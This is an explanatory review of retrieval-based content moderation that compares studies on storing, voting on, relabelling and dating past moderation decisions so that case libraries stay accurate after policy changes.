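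To create a record, the model describes an image, predicts its label and explains the prediction. If the prediction matches the human label, the record enters the library. If not, the model criticises its description, rewrites it and tries again. This second attempt raised the share of labelled images that reached the library from 75 to 90 percent. The system discards the remaining 10 percent, for which the prediction still differs from the human label. Some of these images may be mislabelled, but others may be the hard cases for which a model needs a precedent.

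The model uses the retrieved precedent only as an example and makes its own decision about each new image. The researchers measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses violations or raises false alarms. With only 16 labelled images per policy, GPT-4o scored 0.58 when its prompt listed all 11 policies and 0.73 when it contained one relevant precedent. Claude 3 Sonnet improved from 0.57 to 0.69. The choice of example mattered for LLaVA, a smaller open model, which improved from 0.55 to 0.61 with a retrieved precedent but dropped to 0.34 when its prompt contained the policies and randomly chosen examples.

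A system that is given only one precedent cannot detect that others in the library conflict with it. If the closest of the 15 comments in the earlier example was one that moderators kept, the model would have no information about the nine they removed, and so no reason to treat the case as uncertain or refer it to a person.

A minimum similarity score can keep out irrelevant precedents, but not outdated or contradictory ones that closely resemble the new case. In one comparison, using the closest caption regardless of its score raised F1 by 0.11, while requiring a similarity of at least 0.8 raised it by 0.17.

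The researchers also tested how the system adapts to a new policy by training it on ten policies and then adding an eleventh with 16 labelled images. The system scored 0.66 on the new policy, compared with 0.49 for a guardrail trained on fixed policies. Adding a policy leaves every existing precedent correct. If a company revised a policy instead, the library would still contain rationales based on the old version, and the model might receive one of them as its only precedent.

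### Precedents with meaningless labels

Past cases might help a model by showing how moderators apply a rule, or just by narrowing the list of rules to consider. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) separated these effects in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of prose. For each comment, the model had to choose which rule, if any, the comment broke. Mazzoni and Failla varied whether the model saw the written rules, the five closest precedents or both, and which answers it could choose from.

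Jev was given the full rules and the same list of answers with and without precedents. Adding precedents raised its accuracy from 53 to 65 percent in six large Reddit communities, by 5 points in a broader set of communities, and by 22 points on a test based on Facebook's hate-speech policy. Precedents can therefore help even when a model already has the written rules, a combination Chen and Zhang did not test.

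Laya's accuracy hardly changed on the Reddit tests. In a separate test on offensive language, precedents raised the share of posts that Laya labeled offensive from 61 to 97 percent and made it worse at telling offensive posts from normal ones. Jev improved slightly with the same precedents.

Limiting the answers to rules that appeared in the retrieved precedents raised Jev's overall accuracy on the broader Reddit set from 54 to 58 percent. But the share of violations for which Jev identified the right rule fell from 44 to 29 percent, because it could no longer choose a rule that none of the five precedents had broken. Overall accuracy rose only because half of the comments broke no rule and Jev correctly classified more of those. Chen and Zhang's binding precedents have a similar limit, since the final decision must already appear among the retrieved cases.

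On the Facebook test, Mazzoni and Failla also replaced the names of the 41 policies with arbitrary codes. Each policy kept the same code throughout, and Jev saw no written definitions, so it could work out what a code meant only from the precedents that carried it. It chose the correct answer 52.5 percent of the time with codes and 50.9 percent with the real names. It was also better with codes at judging whether a post broke any policy, though it identified the right policy for slightly more of the violations with the real names.

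Jev could therefore apply past decisions without the names of their labels. This is useful if a community's definition of harassment differs from the everyday meaning. It may also make errors harder to catch, because a model that learns what a label means from precedents has less basis for detecting wrong precedents. Mazzoni and Failla did not test this. They removed identical texts with contradictory labels from several of their datasets, including two sentences from the Facebook dataset, and did not report separate results for cases whose precedents disagreed. They warn that retrieved precedents may reproduce past inconsistency.

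A model's confidence could help decide which cases a person should handle. In the six large communities, Jev was highly confident in 45 percent of its decisions, and about 80 percent of those were correct, compared with 65 percent of all its decisions. It is still unclear whether its confidence drops when precedents conflict.

### Disputed and outdated decisions

Real moderation records give reason to doubt Chen and Zhang's treatment of every past decision as "a reliable source of truth". *The Gray Area* (2026) compared disputed and undisputed decisions in five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities. The disputed cases were inherently harder, and language models did worse on them. A library that stores only one decision per comment doesn't show when moderators disagreed.

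The toxicity test also had fewer contradictions within each group's precedents than an ordinary library would, because Chen and Zhang selected posts on which the groups disagreed but the members of each group largely agreed. This was a sensible way to test whether the method could adapt to a particular group.

The experiment did not account for time either. Chen and Zhang shuffled the cases before dividing them into precedents and test items, so a later decision could serve as a precedent for an earlier comment. The method also gives a new moderator's decision the same weight as the most senior moderator's. The experiment included no change of policy.

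A policy change would make the voting step less reliable, because old decisions would at first outnumber new ones. If 12 of the 15 retrieved cases followed the old policy and three followed the new one, the sorter would have to reject at least ten of the old cases to guarantee the right result. Rejecting nine would leave a tie, which the closest case would decide. The sorter would also need information about the policy change and would have to treat the change as a reason why an old case doesn't apply.

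Because communities change, Chen and Zhang propose several additions, none of which they tested. Another button could let people mark a precedent as relevant but wrong, which would make it a candidate for overturning. If people disagreed about overturning it, they could discuss the case. Software could flag ageing decisions for review. Each decision is linked to the precedents behind it, so a community that overturned a precedent could find the later decisions that relied on it and restore wrongly removed posts.

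They also suggest recording distinguished cases separately from irrelevant ones. At present the label "doesn't apply" covers both bad search results and close cases with one decisive difference, so the next person to retrieve a close case has to work out the difference again. If a search found neither precedents nor distinguished cases, the system could pass the new case to an expert or a jury.

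## Updating a moderation library after a policy change at Xiaohongshu

Chen and Zhang's method leaves old decisions unchanged, so whoever sorts the retrieved cases has to know which ones a policy change affects. Another option is to correct the stored decisions before anyone retrieves them. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social media app RedNote. Their system, also called CaseLaw, moderates posts that stir up hostility between men and women. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases in the library and don't change the software.

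### How stored cases vote

A case record has six parts: the original post, a structured summary, a vector, a risk label, the reason for the label and a similarity threshold. A model called NoteCap writes the summary. It copies about six to eight suspicious sentences or fragments word for word and adds the post's main claim, topic, subtopic and style of expression, such as a complaint. The system computes the vector from this summary. Lu and colleagues trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts and then froze it, so a policy change doesn't alter the summaries or the vectors.

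Much of the system's accuracy comes from these summaries. In a test on 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts, it correctly identified 88 percent of the safe posts and 85 percent of the unsafe ones. It identified only 69 and 65 percent when the vectors were computed from the raw posts. Ordinary summaries gave results in between, and Lu and colleagues argue that they can omit the words that make a post risky.

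For each new post, the system fetches the 16 closest cases. A case may vote only if

*s* ≥ *τ*,

where *s* is its cosine similarity to the new post and *τ* is its own threshold. Every eligible case has one vote, and the label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the winner is the one whose voters are more similar to the new post on average. If they are still tied, or if no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human moderator. No language model reviews the result, and the stored reasons serve only people who later check the decision.

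The thresholds differ because some cases are less reliable. A post with veiled hostility may resemble many harmless posts, so it gets a high threshold and its vote counts only for very close matches. Lu and colleagues test several thresholds for each case on a separate set of labelled posts and pick one that catches violations without flagging too many safe posts.

### A vote before and after relabelling

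One change to the Xiaohongshu policy exempts posts that only explain the law or how to avoid a risk, as long as they don't connect the advice to real events or public controversies. Suppose a user posts a guide to getting a protection order against a violent partner, and the system fetches five cases instead of 16, to keep the count short.

| Stored post | Similarity | Threshold | Old label | New label |
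|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to protection orders | 0.91 | 0.80 | Mid-risk | Safe |
| Guide to keeping evidence of domestic violence | 0.88 | 0.82 | Mid-risk | Safe |
| Similar advice with comments on a famous trial | 0.86 | 0.80 | Mid-risk | Mid-risk |
| Opening hours of a legal advice centre | 0.84 | 0.80 | Safe | Safe |
| Sarcastic post about husbands | 0.83 | 0.90 | High-risk | High-risk |

The sarcastic post falls short of its threshold and isn't counted in the vote. Mid-risk wins three to one with the old labels, but Safe wins by the same margin after moderators relabel the two guides. The post about the trial keeps its label because the exemption excludes real events, so moderators have to read each case rather than relabel everything that looks similar.

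If the moderators relabel the second guide but miss the first, the vote is tied two to two. The two Mid-risk cases have a higher average similarity to the new post (0.885) than the two Safe cases (0.86), so the post is labelled Mid-risk. It would have been labelled Safe if the moderators had relabelled both guides.

Relabelling would also help the tenant who asked about her deposit. Once the January refusal is relabelled "give general information", it and the April answer outvote the refusal to the 17-year-old. But that refusal still counts against her if it reaches its threshold. A library with several such refusals could produce the wrong answer, because relabelling deals only with superseded cases and doesn't distinguish valid ones.

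### The policy-change test

Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 public posts, which 20 expert moderators sorted into four levels: Safe, Low-risk, Mid-risk and High-risk. They used 40,000 posts for the library and for training other systems, 5,000 to set the thresholds and 5,000 for testing. Content-safety experts then wrote four exemptions. Besides legal and safety advice, these cover:

- sad or frustrated feelings without hostility, such as missing a former partner;
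- constructive posts, such as a story of a couple who came to understand each other;
- factual discussion of one person that doesn't generalise to all men or all women.

The exemptions moved 10,000 posts, a fifth of the total, to a lower risk level. The posts themselves stayed the same.

Lu and colleagues compared CaseLaw with five other systems. The strongest, Meta's Class-RAG, uses a specially trained model that reads retrieved examples. The "fine-tuned" system was a language model trained on the labelled posts. The "fixed few-shot" system gave a language model examples from CaseLaw's original library, with its old labels unchanged throughout. The "zero-shot" system received policy information but no examples. Llama Guard is a general safety model with its own categories, which Lu and colleagues matched to the four risk levels.

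In the table, precision is the percentage of posts given a label that deserved it, and recall is the percentage of posts deserving a label that received it. Both are averages over the four levels.

| System | What changed with the policy | Precision before and after | Recall before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | Labels and other details of affected cases | 84.6 → 82.9 | 83.9 → 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | Not stated | 79.5 → 66.0 | 78.6 → 66.1 |
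| Fine-tuned model | Not stated | 77.2 → 65.1 | 76.6 → 65.6 |
| Fixed few-shot | Nothing in the library | 64.9 → 54.1 | 64.9 → 53.8 |
| Llama Guard | Nothing in the model | 58.8 → 50.3 | 58.8 → 50.1 |
| Zero-shot | Presumably the policy in the prompt | 49.8 → 45.9 | 49.8 → 46.1 |

The fixed few-shot system lost about 11 points, which gives a rough idea of how much performance drops when a library is not revised. Outdated labels may not explain the whole loss. The zero-shot system had no stored examples and still lost about 4 points, so the new policy was probably harder to apply. Testing CaseLaw with its old labels would have been a cleaner comparison, but Lu and colleagues did not report that result. CaseLaw might have lost more than the few-shot system, because a vote counts every eligible case, while a language model can sometimes ignore a bad example.

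The comparison with Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model is less informative because Lu and colleagues do not state whether they edited Class-RAG's library or retrained the fine-tuned model. The scores suggest that they may not have done either. Both systems lost between 14 and 17 percent of their earlier scores, and so did the fixed few-shot system, whose library did not change. A system that kept applying the old policy would lose about that much when a fifth of the labels changed.

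The test is therefore good evidence that a library stays accurate when moderators relabel it properly, but weak evidence that relabelling is more accurate than retraining a model on the same new labels. The practical reason to relabel is to avoid retraining.

### When the model doesn't follow the library

In Class-RAG, which Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) built to block requests for harmful images, the library influences the decision but doesn't determine it. Its main library has 7,050 prompts, each with a label, a vector and a written explanation. For every new prompt, the system fetches the two closest safe examples and the two closest unsafe ones. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters then reads all four and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Because the system always fetches examples with both labels, the model has to judge which ones fit the new prompt better.

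Chen and colleagues tested whether the model would follow a changed library by reversing every label and removing the explanations. The model's classification changed from "safe" to "unsafe" for 99.5 percent of the safe prompts, but from "unsafe" to "safe" for only 12.3 percent of the unsafe prompts. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's earlier safety training, which had taught it to recognise unsafe content however the examples were labelled.

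This matters for the Xiaohongshu test because all four exemptions made the policy more lenient, so Class-RAG might have kept flagging exempted posts even with a fully relabelled library. CaseLaw's vote has no such bias because it only counts the current labels, but it also has no protection against a careless editor who marks dangerous posts as safe. Reversing every label in a library is an extreme test, however, and a model may respond differently when only a fifth of them change.

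Adding cases worked much better. On an unfamiliar set of prompts, Class-RAG initially scored 0.229 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well it finds unsafe prompts without raising false alarms. After Chen and colleagues added 1,691 examples from the same sources as the test prompts, it scored 0.791. They also tested prompts disguised with typing errors and other tricks. Across the disguised and undisguised prompts, the average score rose from 0.235 to 0.501 with the first 212 examples and to 0.677 with all 1,691. A small number of varied examples can extend a library to new kinds of content. Changing decisions about familiar content also requires finding the old examples, which otherwise remain in the library.

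Chen and colleagues say library edits take effect within minutes or hours, while retraining usually takes days or weeks. Some companies retrain faster. In *VLM as Policy*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a "common-law" system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, that can update its policy every day. The company adds new violations to the training data and retrains the model, which doesn't consult a library when it judges a video. In trials on the platform, the system reduced user reports by 20 percent.

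Adding new violations suits a policy that is getting stricter. If the company relaxes a rule, the old violations have already shaped the model, and moderators can't look one up and change it, so they would have to correct the training data and retrain the model. With a library, they can change a single decision and check its effect on the next vote.

### Finding the affected cases

Spotify researchers Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) warn in *Policy-as-Prompt* that relabelling old data after a policy revision is often impractical. The Xiaohongshu procedure reduces the work by using two searches to find cases that may need new labels. Moderators first search for the stored cases whose vectors are closest to those of typical posts covered by the new rule. They then search for keywords, such as the people or subjects the rule concerns. They read the results and change the labels and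 reasons where the new rule applies.

This can still be a lot of work. If the policy changes affected the same share of the library as of the whole dataset, about 8,000 of its 40,000 cases needed new labels. Moderators would also have to read many similar cases that the exemptions didn't cover.

Lu and colleagues do not report how many affected cases these searches find. Their dataset already had a new label for every affected post, so they could have updated the library without searching. The test therefore can't show how accurate CaseLaw would be if a search missed some affected cases.

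Missing a few scattered cases would probably do little harm, because each post's label comes from a vote among up to 16 cases. But moderators are likely to miss cases in groups. If they search with posts about break-ups, they might miss posts by people who have never found a partner, even though the same exemption covers both. New posts by people who have never found a partner would then mostly match unrevised cases and get the wrong label. Researchers could measure this risk by leaving different groups of affected cases unrevised and repeating the test.

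The frozen summaries could cause a similar problem. The exemption for legal advice depends on whether a post mentions a real event. If NoteCap leaves out that fact, an exempt post and a prohibited one can have nearly identical vectors, and neither the search nor the vote can distinguish them. The summaries worked well for the four exemptions in the test, but a later rule may depend on a detail that NoteCap doesn't preserve. The library keeps the original posts, so the company could write new summaries, but it would then have to recompute the vectors and check the thresholds.

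A policy change may require recalibrating the thresholds even when the summaries can stay the same. Lu and colleagues set each threshold by testing how well it separated safe posts from violations, and a policy change alters which posts count as violations. They mention recalibration as a possible update, but their instructions for handling a policy change cover only labels and reasons.

New cases enter the library in batches. The system first keeps them in a separate store, where they can't affect decisions, and moderators check a sample against the current policy. A batch can join the library if the moderators agree with at least 95 percent of the sampled labels. Otherwise it stays out until somebody corrects it.

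This check can miss errors concentrated in one part of the policy. Suppose a new exemption applies to 3 percent of a batch, and all of those posts are labeled wrongly but the rest are correct. The batch is still 97 percent accurate and will probably pass. The library then gains wrong precedents on the question the revision was meant to settle. A separate check of posts the new rule might cover would be more likely to catch them.

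### When the most common case wins

Voting assumes that each case adds some independent evidence. Suppose moderators flagged a popular post about a break-up and 12 near-copies before the policy exempted sad feelings, then approved one similar post under the new rule. If nobody has relabelled the older posts, the vote can go 13 to one in favour of flagging, even though those 13 cases all reflect the same judgement.

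Lu and colleagues tested how near-duplicates affect CaseLaw's accuracy by filling a library of 40,000 cases with different shares of them. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results. CaseLaw scored 83.8 with no near-duplicates, 76.3 when half the cases had at least one, and 69.5 when three-quarters did.

Part of this loss comes from having fewer distinct cases, but the duplicates themselves also seem to do harm. The library with the most near-duplicates still had 17,240 distinct groups of cases, yet it did worse than an ordinary library of 5,000 cases, which scored 72.3. The two libraries were built differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that deleting near-duplicates could improve a library while making it smaller.

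An uneven mix of labels hurt performance about as much. CaseLaw scored 83.8 with equal numbers of each label, but 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. Recall for the label it handled worst fell from 77 to 51 percent. A common label has more cases near any new post, so it can win the vote when the evidence is evenly divided.

The mix of safe and harmful posts on real platforms can be far more uneven than that. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) judged only 2.7 percent of randomly chosen posts on the social network Bluesky harmful. A library that stored every decision on such posts would have about 36 safe cases for each harmful one. Relabelling can also make a balanced library uneven, because exemptions move cases from higher risk levels to lower ones.

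Lu and colleagues recommend balancing the labels and admitting cases that differ from those already stored. Class-RAG avoids the problem of uneven labels by always retrieving two safe and two unsafe examples, but the two examples with the same label could still be near-duplicates. Removing duplicates also discards information, since twenty consistent decisions are a sign that a question is settled. A library could record how many decisions a case represents without giving it that many votes.

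### Retrieving the current policy instead

A company can avoid relabelling thousands of cases by storing the policy and giving the model the relevant passages. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by Contextual AI that does this for hate speech. The system finds the policy passages relevant to a post, and a language model decides whether the post breaks those rules. An editor can change the rules by editing the policy document.

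Willats and colleagues tested this by adding Trump voters, homeless people and furries (a subculture of people who identify with animal characters) to the policy's list of protected groups. They used templates to generate 460 test posts about each group. The system's F1 score on these posts was 0.972, compared with 0.988 on the original groups. They then removed one group at a time. The system correctly allowed 97 to 99 percent of the posts about the removed group, most of which were attacks that the policy had previously prohibited.

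The edits also affected groups whose protection hadn't changed. The system caught 94 percent of attacks on Trump voters when the policy protected Trump voters, furries and homeless people, but 86 percent when it stopped protecting furries and 85 percent when it stopped protecting homeless people. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions in the policy caused the drop. Relabelling a case can also affect other posts, but only those similar enough for the case to count in the vote on their labels, whereas an edit to the policy text can change how the model interprets the rest of the policy.

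The model also has to follow the new policy when the policy changes. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 265 images under different policies. A nude image, for example, might be acceptable under a policy for medical education but not under one for family entertainment. A model earned credit only if it answered correctly under both policies. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model used by CaseLaw's zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned competitors, scored 18.6 out of 100, or 29.8 when it reasoned before answering. This may partly explain why the zero-shot system did so badly at Xiaohongshu.

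Gemini 3 Flash did better, with 50.6. Song and colleagues then trained a smaller model on pairs in which the image stayed the same but the policy and the correct answer changed, and it scored 72.1. Current models may score higher than those in the test, but a company should still check that its model changes its decisions when the policy changes, because good average accuracy doesn't guarantee it. One specialised safety model had an F1 score of 59.2 on the same test but scored only 3.2 on the paired questions.

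Majumdar and colleagues compared policy text with past decisions. On 1,000 random Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the best set of examples. The sample contained only about 27 harmful posts, so the two scores are effectively tied. The examples made the model 2.7 times as expensive to run. CaseLaw avoids most of this cost because it takes a vote among its stored cases without running them through a language model.

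Models did best when their examples were typical posts from each category. They did much worse with the closest matches to the new post, which most case libraries would retrieve, and flagged too many posts, especially as rude. Majumdar and colleagues retrieved ten posts for every type of violation, however distant the match, so a harmless post could come with ten similar-looking posts that Bluesky had labelled rude. CaseLaw's thresholds might exclude many of these. Some of the examples were probably also mislabelled, since the researchers judged about 16 percent of a separate sample of Bluesky's flagged posts to be safe.

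A model could also judge each stored case under both the old and new policies, and send moderators the cases where its answer changed. This might find affected cases that a similarity search misses. But the scores in Song and colleagues' test suggest it would miss some too, so using it alongside the search would be safer than replacing the search.

Neither Majumdar and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues tested the two approaches together through a policy change. Majumdar and colleagues did not test any policy change and left the effects of such changes to future research.

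### What the case record leaves out

Each CaseLaw record holds one label, so a new label replaces the old one. Lu and colleagues keep versions of their label revisions and lists of affected cases, but the vote uses only the current labels. A company that copied the case record without this separate history might be unable to show on appeal that an old decision was correct when it was made. Validity intervals would preserve that information in the record itself.

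The history also shows why a label changed. If a moderator made a mistake, the company should probably restore the post and check the moderator's other decisions. If the decision was correct but the policy later changed, the company may have no reason to do either. Without a history, the two relabelled cases look the same, and the company would have to repeat the whole search if it later withdrew an exemption.

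The case records at Xiaohongshu don't show which policy a decision was based on. The records in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* do, so moderators could list every case decided under a policy before revising it. But a single policy covers Xiaohongshu's whole library, so that list would include every case. Recording the specific rule behind each decision would be more useful, because moderators could then find affected cases that are worded differently from the examples they search with.

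CaseLaw also gives each decision one vote regardless of who made it, so when an appeals panel overrules a moderator, the panel's decision counts no more than the moderator's. The panel can change future results only if somebody also relabels the similar cases that contradict it. Under the rule of Di Florio and colleagues, the panel's decision would prevail immediately, but applying that rule requires a record of who made each decision and when. CaseLaw could store both facts without retraining NoteCap or recomputing any vectors, but it would need a new voting rule to use them.

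## Keeping old versions and retrieving the one in force

A library can keep both versions of a decision and record when each one applied, instead of relabelling the old one, but the search must then pick the right version. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the deadline is almost equally similar to both versions.

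### Picking the right version of a document

Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, built a system of that name for software manuals, in which a function may be experimental in one release and deprecated in the next. Before anyone asks a question, the system arranges the manuals in a graph, a network of linked records with five levels:

- categories of documents;
- documents;
- the versions of each document, linked in order;
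- passages of text from each version;
- changes from one version to the next.

The system takes the changes from a published change log if there is one. Otherwise a program compares consecutive versions and a language model describes the differences.

A language model first classifies each question and identifies the document and version it names. If the question is about content, such as how stable a function is in version 15.14.0 of the programming tool Node.js, the system runs an ordinary similarity search on passages from that version only. If the question is about which versions exist or when something changed, the system uses the graph's records of versions and changes.

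Huwiler and colleagues tested VersionRAG on VersionQA, a set of 100 questions they wrote about 34 files of software documentation. They compared it with plain retrieval, which fetched the five most similar passages from any version, and with GraphRAG, which links the people and things that a text mentions but doesn't track versions. With DeepSeek-R1 70B as the language model, VersionRAG answered 90 percent of the questions correctly, GraphRAG 64 percent and plain retrieval 58 percent.

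Forty of the questions didn't depend on the version at all. The percentages that Huwiler and colleagues report for each type of question imply these numbers of correct answers:

| Type of question | Questions | Plain retrieval | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, no particular version | 40 | 35 | 36 |
| Content of a named version | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| Which versions exist | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| What changed, and when | 20 | 5 | 14 |

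Almost all of the gain therefore came from the 60 questions about versions, where the score rose from 23 to 54. The hardest were ten questions about changes that no change log mentioned. VersionRAG got six right, and the other two systems got at most one. The result also depends on the language model. With Llama 3 8B, which misclassified the type of question about a quarter of the time, VersionRAG scored only 55 percent, compared with 47 percent for plain retrieval.

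This is good but small-scale evidence for restricting the search when a question names a version. People who appeal a decision usually know its date rather than the version, and VersionRAG can't work out which version was current on a given date. Cases also differ from manuals. A new edition of a manual restates everything that still holds, but nobody decides all the old cases again when a policy changes. A search limited to cases decided under the current policy would therefore miss older ones that are still valid, so each case needs its own dates.

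### A record with a start and an end

The January refusal to the adult tenant could have this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts | An adult tenant asks how to recover a withheld deposit |
| Decision | Refuse |
| Policy version | 1 |
| Applies from | 12 January |
| Applies until | 1 March |
| Superseding case | The March revision, entered as a decision of the company's highest body |
| Scope of the supersession | Adults who ask for general information |
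| End date entered on | 3 March |

A case applies from its start date up to, but not including, its end date. A case with no end date is still in force.

Suppose another adult tenant asks about her deposit on 15 June. The system searches for cases in force on that day, which excludes the January refusal and includes the April answer, so she gets general information. On the same day, a different user complains that the assistant refused the same question on 20 January. The system searches for cases in force on 20 January and finds the refusal but not the April answer. Because the library kept the refusal instead of overwriting it, the company can tell this user that the refusal was correct at the time and then answer the question.

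The last field in the record, the date of entry, helps explain why the assistant wrongly refused a third user on 2 March. The new policy was already in force, but nobody entered the January case's end date until the following day. Rajah (2026), in *post-graph-rag*, calls the date of entry "belief time". With both the end date and the date of entry, the company can see that the assistant followed the library correctly but the library was a day or two out of date. *TimelyRAG* (2026) applies a related rule that a document can support an answer only if it was available before the question was asked.

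A revision should also state which events it covers. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (De Martim, 2025) gives the example of a tax law that is in force in October but covers only taxable events from January. A more lenient criminal law can cover acts committed before it existed. If a tenant asked her question on 27 February and the assistant answered on 2 March, the right answer depends on whether the revision goes by the date of the request or of the reply.

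### Why age is a poor substitute for an end date

Many systems don't record end dates and simply favour newer documents. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses this formula:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days / 14).

The second part halves every 14 days. Suppose a user asks on 15 June for help signing her landlord's name on a form. A reviewer refused a nearly identical request on 16 January, and that refusal is still valid because both versions of the policy forbid forgery. On 1 June, another reviewer approved a similar request by mistake.

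| Stored decision | Age | Similarity | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse (correct) | 150 days | 0.90 | 0.0006 | 0.63 |
| Help (wrong) | 14 days | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The age-based score ranks the mistake above the correct refusal, which would have ranked first on similarity alone. Even if the January request had matched the new one perfectly, the refusal would have scored only 0.70.

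A longer half-life would raise the old refusal's score. With a half-life of one year, the refusal would score higher than its competitor, 0.856 to 0.852. But superseded cases would then lose weight just as slowly, and the formula was meant to demote them.

Another option is to let different kinds of information age at different rates. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives a medical example in which a single rate of decay ranks blood-pressure readings from 100 days ago above a genetic mutation that the patient still has. The paper's method learns a separate rate for each kind of fact, which ranks the mutation above the readings. Separate rates can't solve the problem in the tenancy library, which holds two January refusals of the same age and kind. One expired on 1 March because the policy changed, and the other is still valid. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* argues that a legal rule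 stops applying because of a recognised act, such as a repeal, and that a system can't infer that act from trends in what people write.

### SmartVector's mixed score

Xu's system, SmartVector, combines age with validity dates. It ranks each stored item by

score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.25 × time + 0.25 × confidence + 0.15 × relations.

The time score starts at 1 and halves every 30 days while the item is valid. Outside the validity interval, it is fixed at 0.05. Confidence starts at a value that depends on the source, such as 0.95 for an official database or 0.30 for a chat message. It also halves every 30 days, but user feedback can raise or lower it. The relations score is a small bonus for items with many links to other items.

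Half of the total weight therefore depends on age. After about 130 days, a valid item's time score drops below the 0.05 given to an expired one. On 15 June, for example, the refusal to help with forgery, which is still in force, would have a time score of 0.03, while the superseded January refusal about the deposit would have 0.05. A designer could avoid this by giving every valid item the same time score.

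Xu tested SmartVector on an artificial library. A program generated four dated versions of a policy on each of 60 topics, such as parental leave and spending limits. For 18 topics, it also added a recent chat message with a wrong figure. The roughly 140 test questions covered the current rule, the rule on a past date, and the current rule on topics with an incorrect chat message.

| Ranking method | All questions | Rule on a past date | Topics with a false rumour |
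|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 31% | 2% | 62% |
| Similarity and time | 67% | 72% | 71% |
| Full SmartVector score | 62% | 70% | 62% |

Dates made the biggest difference, especially for questions about the past. The full score did worse than similarity and time alone. It was also no better than plain retrieval at resisting rumours, although the confidence score was meant to help with that. Xu suggests that the confidence score favoured authoritative but older documents.

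The evidence is synthetic, with no real policies or users. It comes from a single random run that used a simple word-matching search instead of an embedding model. Real policies are less tidy than the generated ones, in which each topic has one clearly correct version at any time. Xu didn't compare the score with a filter that removes expired items before ranking. On this data, such a filter would have left only one official version of each rule.

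### Filtering or penalising

In the forgery example, a filter on validity dates would not remove the wrong decision of 1 June, which has no end date because nobody has overruled it. But the filter would also keep the January refusal, which would then rank first by similarity.

*NuggetIndex* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) compared such a filter with simpler ways of using dates, using Wikipedia-based questions about facts that change over time. A search that ignored dates found 49.7 percent of the needed facts, and 84 percent of the facts it covered were valid on the relevant date. Favouring recent documents raised the share of valid facts to 92 percent but found only 0.2 percent of the needed facts. Searching only documents from within 180 days of the relevant date had the same result. A document's date is a poor guide to when its facts are valid, since a document from 2018 may state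 a fact that remains true until 2022.

Filtering by each fact's own validity interval worked much better. It found 34.3 percent of the needed facts, and 93 percent of the covered facts were valid. It found about 30 percent fewer of the needed facts than the search without dates, although Zerhoudi and colleagues describe this as "no recall loss". When they switched off only the filter in a smaller test, the share of needed facts found rose from 34 to 46 percent.

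Wrong dates probably explain some of this loss. The software inferred each interval from the text and, if the text gave no start date, used the date of the document. A fact that had been true for years could therefore appear to begin on the document's date. A hard filter then excludes the fact from the results for any question about an earlier date, whereas a penalty would only lower its rank.

*TimelyRAG* lowers a document's score when the question's date falls outside the document's validity interval, and the penalty grows with the distance to the nearest end of the interval. An old case that is still valid on that date keeps its full score. But a case that expired the day before is barely penalised, although it is no more valid than one that expired ten years earlier. A hard filter is therefore the better choice when a policy revision sets an exact date, while a penalty makes more sense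 for old cases whose dates somebody had to estimate.

A case library also needs a rule for missing dates. Rajah's system treats a fact with no stated period as always valid, which avoids hiding good information. Under the same rule, a superseded case would stay in use until somebody entered its end date. Finding the cases that need an end date takes the same work as finding the ones that need a new label at Xiaohongshu.

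### Marking a case instead of deleting it

Wikidata, a public database of facts, lets editors mark a statement as deprecated. Queries then leave it out unless somebody asks for it. For example, the claim that the Earth is the centre of the cosmos can stay in the database with its references. A case library can do the same with superseded decisions and search them only for complaints, audits and other questions about the past.

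Keeping old cases helps only if ordinary searches skip them. Yadav tested a memory system on facts that changed, such as version numbers and function names. The system answered 99 percent of the questions correctly on average when it marked replaced facts as expired and left them out of searches, but only 33 percent when it searched everything. The test used simple templates in which one value replaced another, so a program could easily tell which fact had expired. A policy revision seldom identifies the cases it affects so clearly.

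Deprecation is also easier to reverse. If the company withdrew the March revision in September, reviewers could use the "superseding case" field to find every case the revision had closed. They should add a second validity interval starting in September, because erasing the old end date would make the record wrongly show that the January refusal had applied throughout the summer.

The links can also show which other decisions need checking. When somebody replaces an item in SmartVector, the system lowers its confidence in items that depend on it by 0.15, and in items that depend on those by 0.075. It also flags them for review. For precedents, the flag is more useful than the lower score, because a decision that relied on a superseded case may be wrong or may have other good reasons behind it, and somebody has to read it to find out.

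### When a revision undoes only one ground

Suppose that on 20 January a tenant asked how to recover her deposit and also asked for help forging her landlord's signature on a receipt. The reviewer refused and gave two reasons.

| Ground for refusing | Applies from | Applies until | Enough on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant may not discuss a user's own dispute | 20 January | 1 March | Yes |
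| The assistant may not help with forgery | 20 January | No end date | Yes |

The March revision undid the first ground but not the second. If the case had only one end date, the company would have to either close it and lose a good precedent against forgery, or leave it open and let it count against adults who only want to know about their deposits. With an end date for each ground, the case still applies to requests for forged signatures but no longer affects ordinary questions about deposits.

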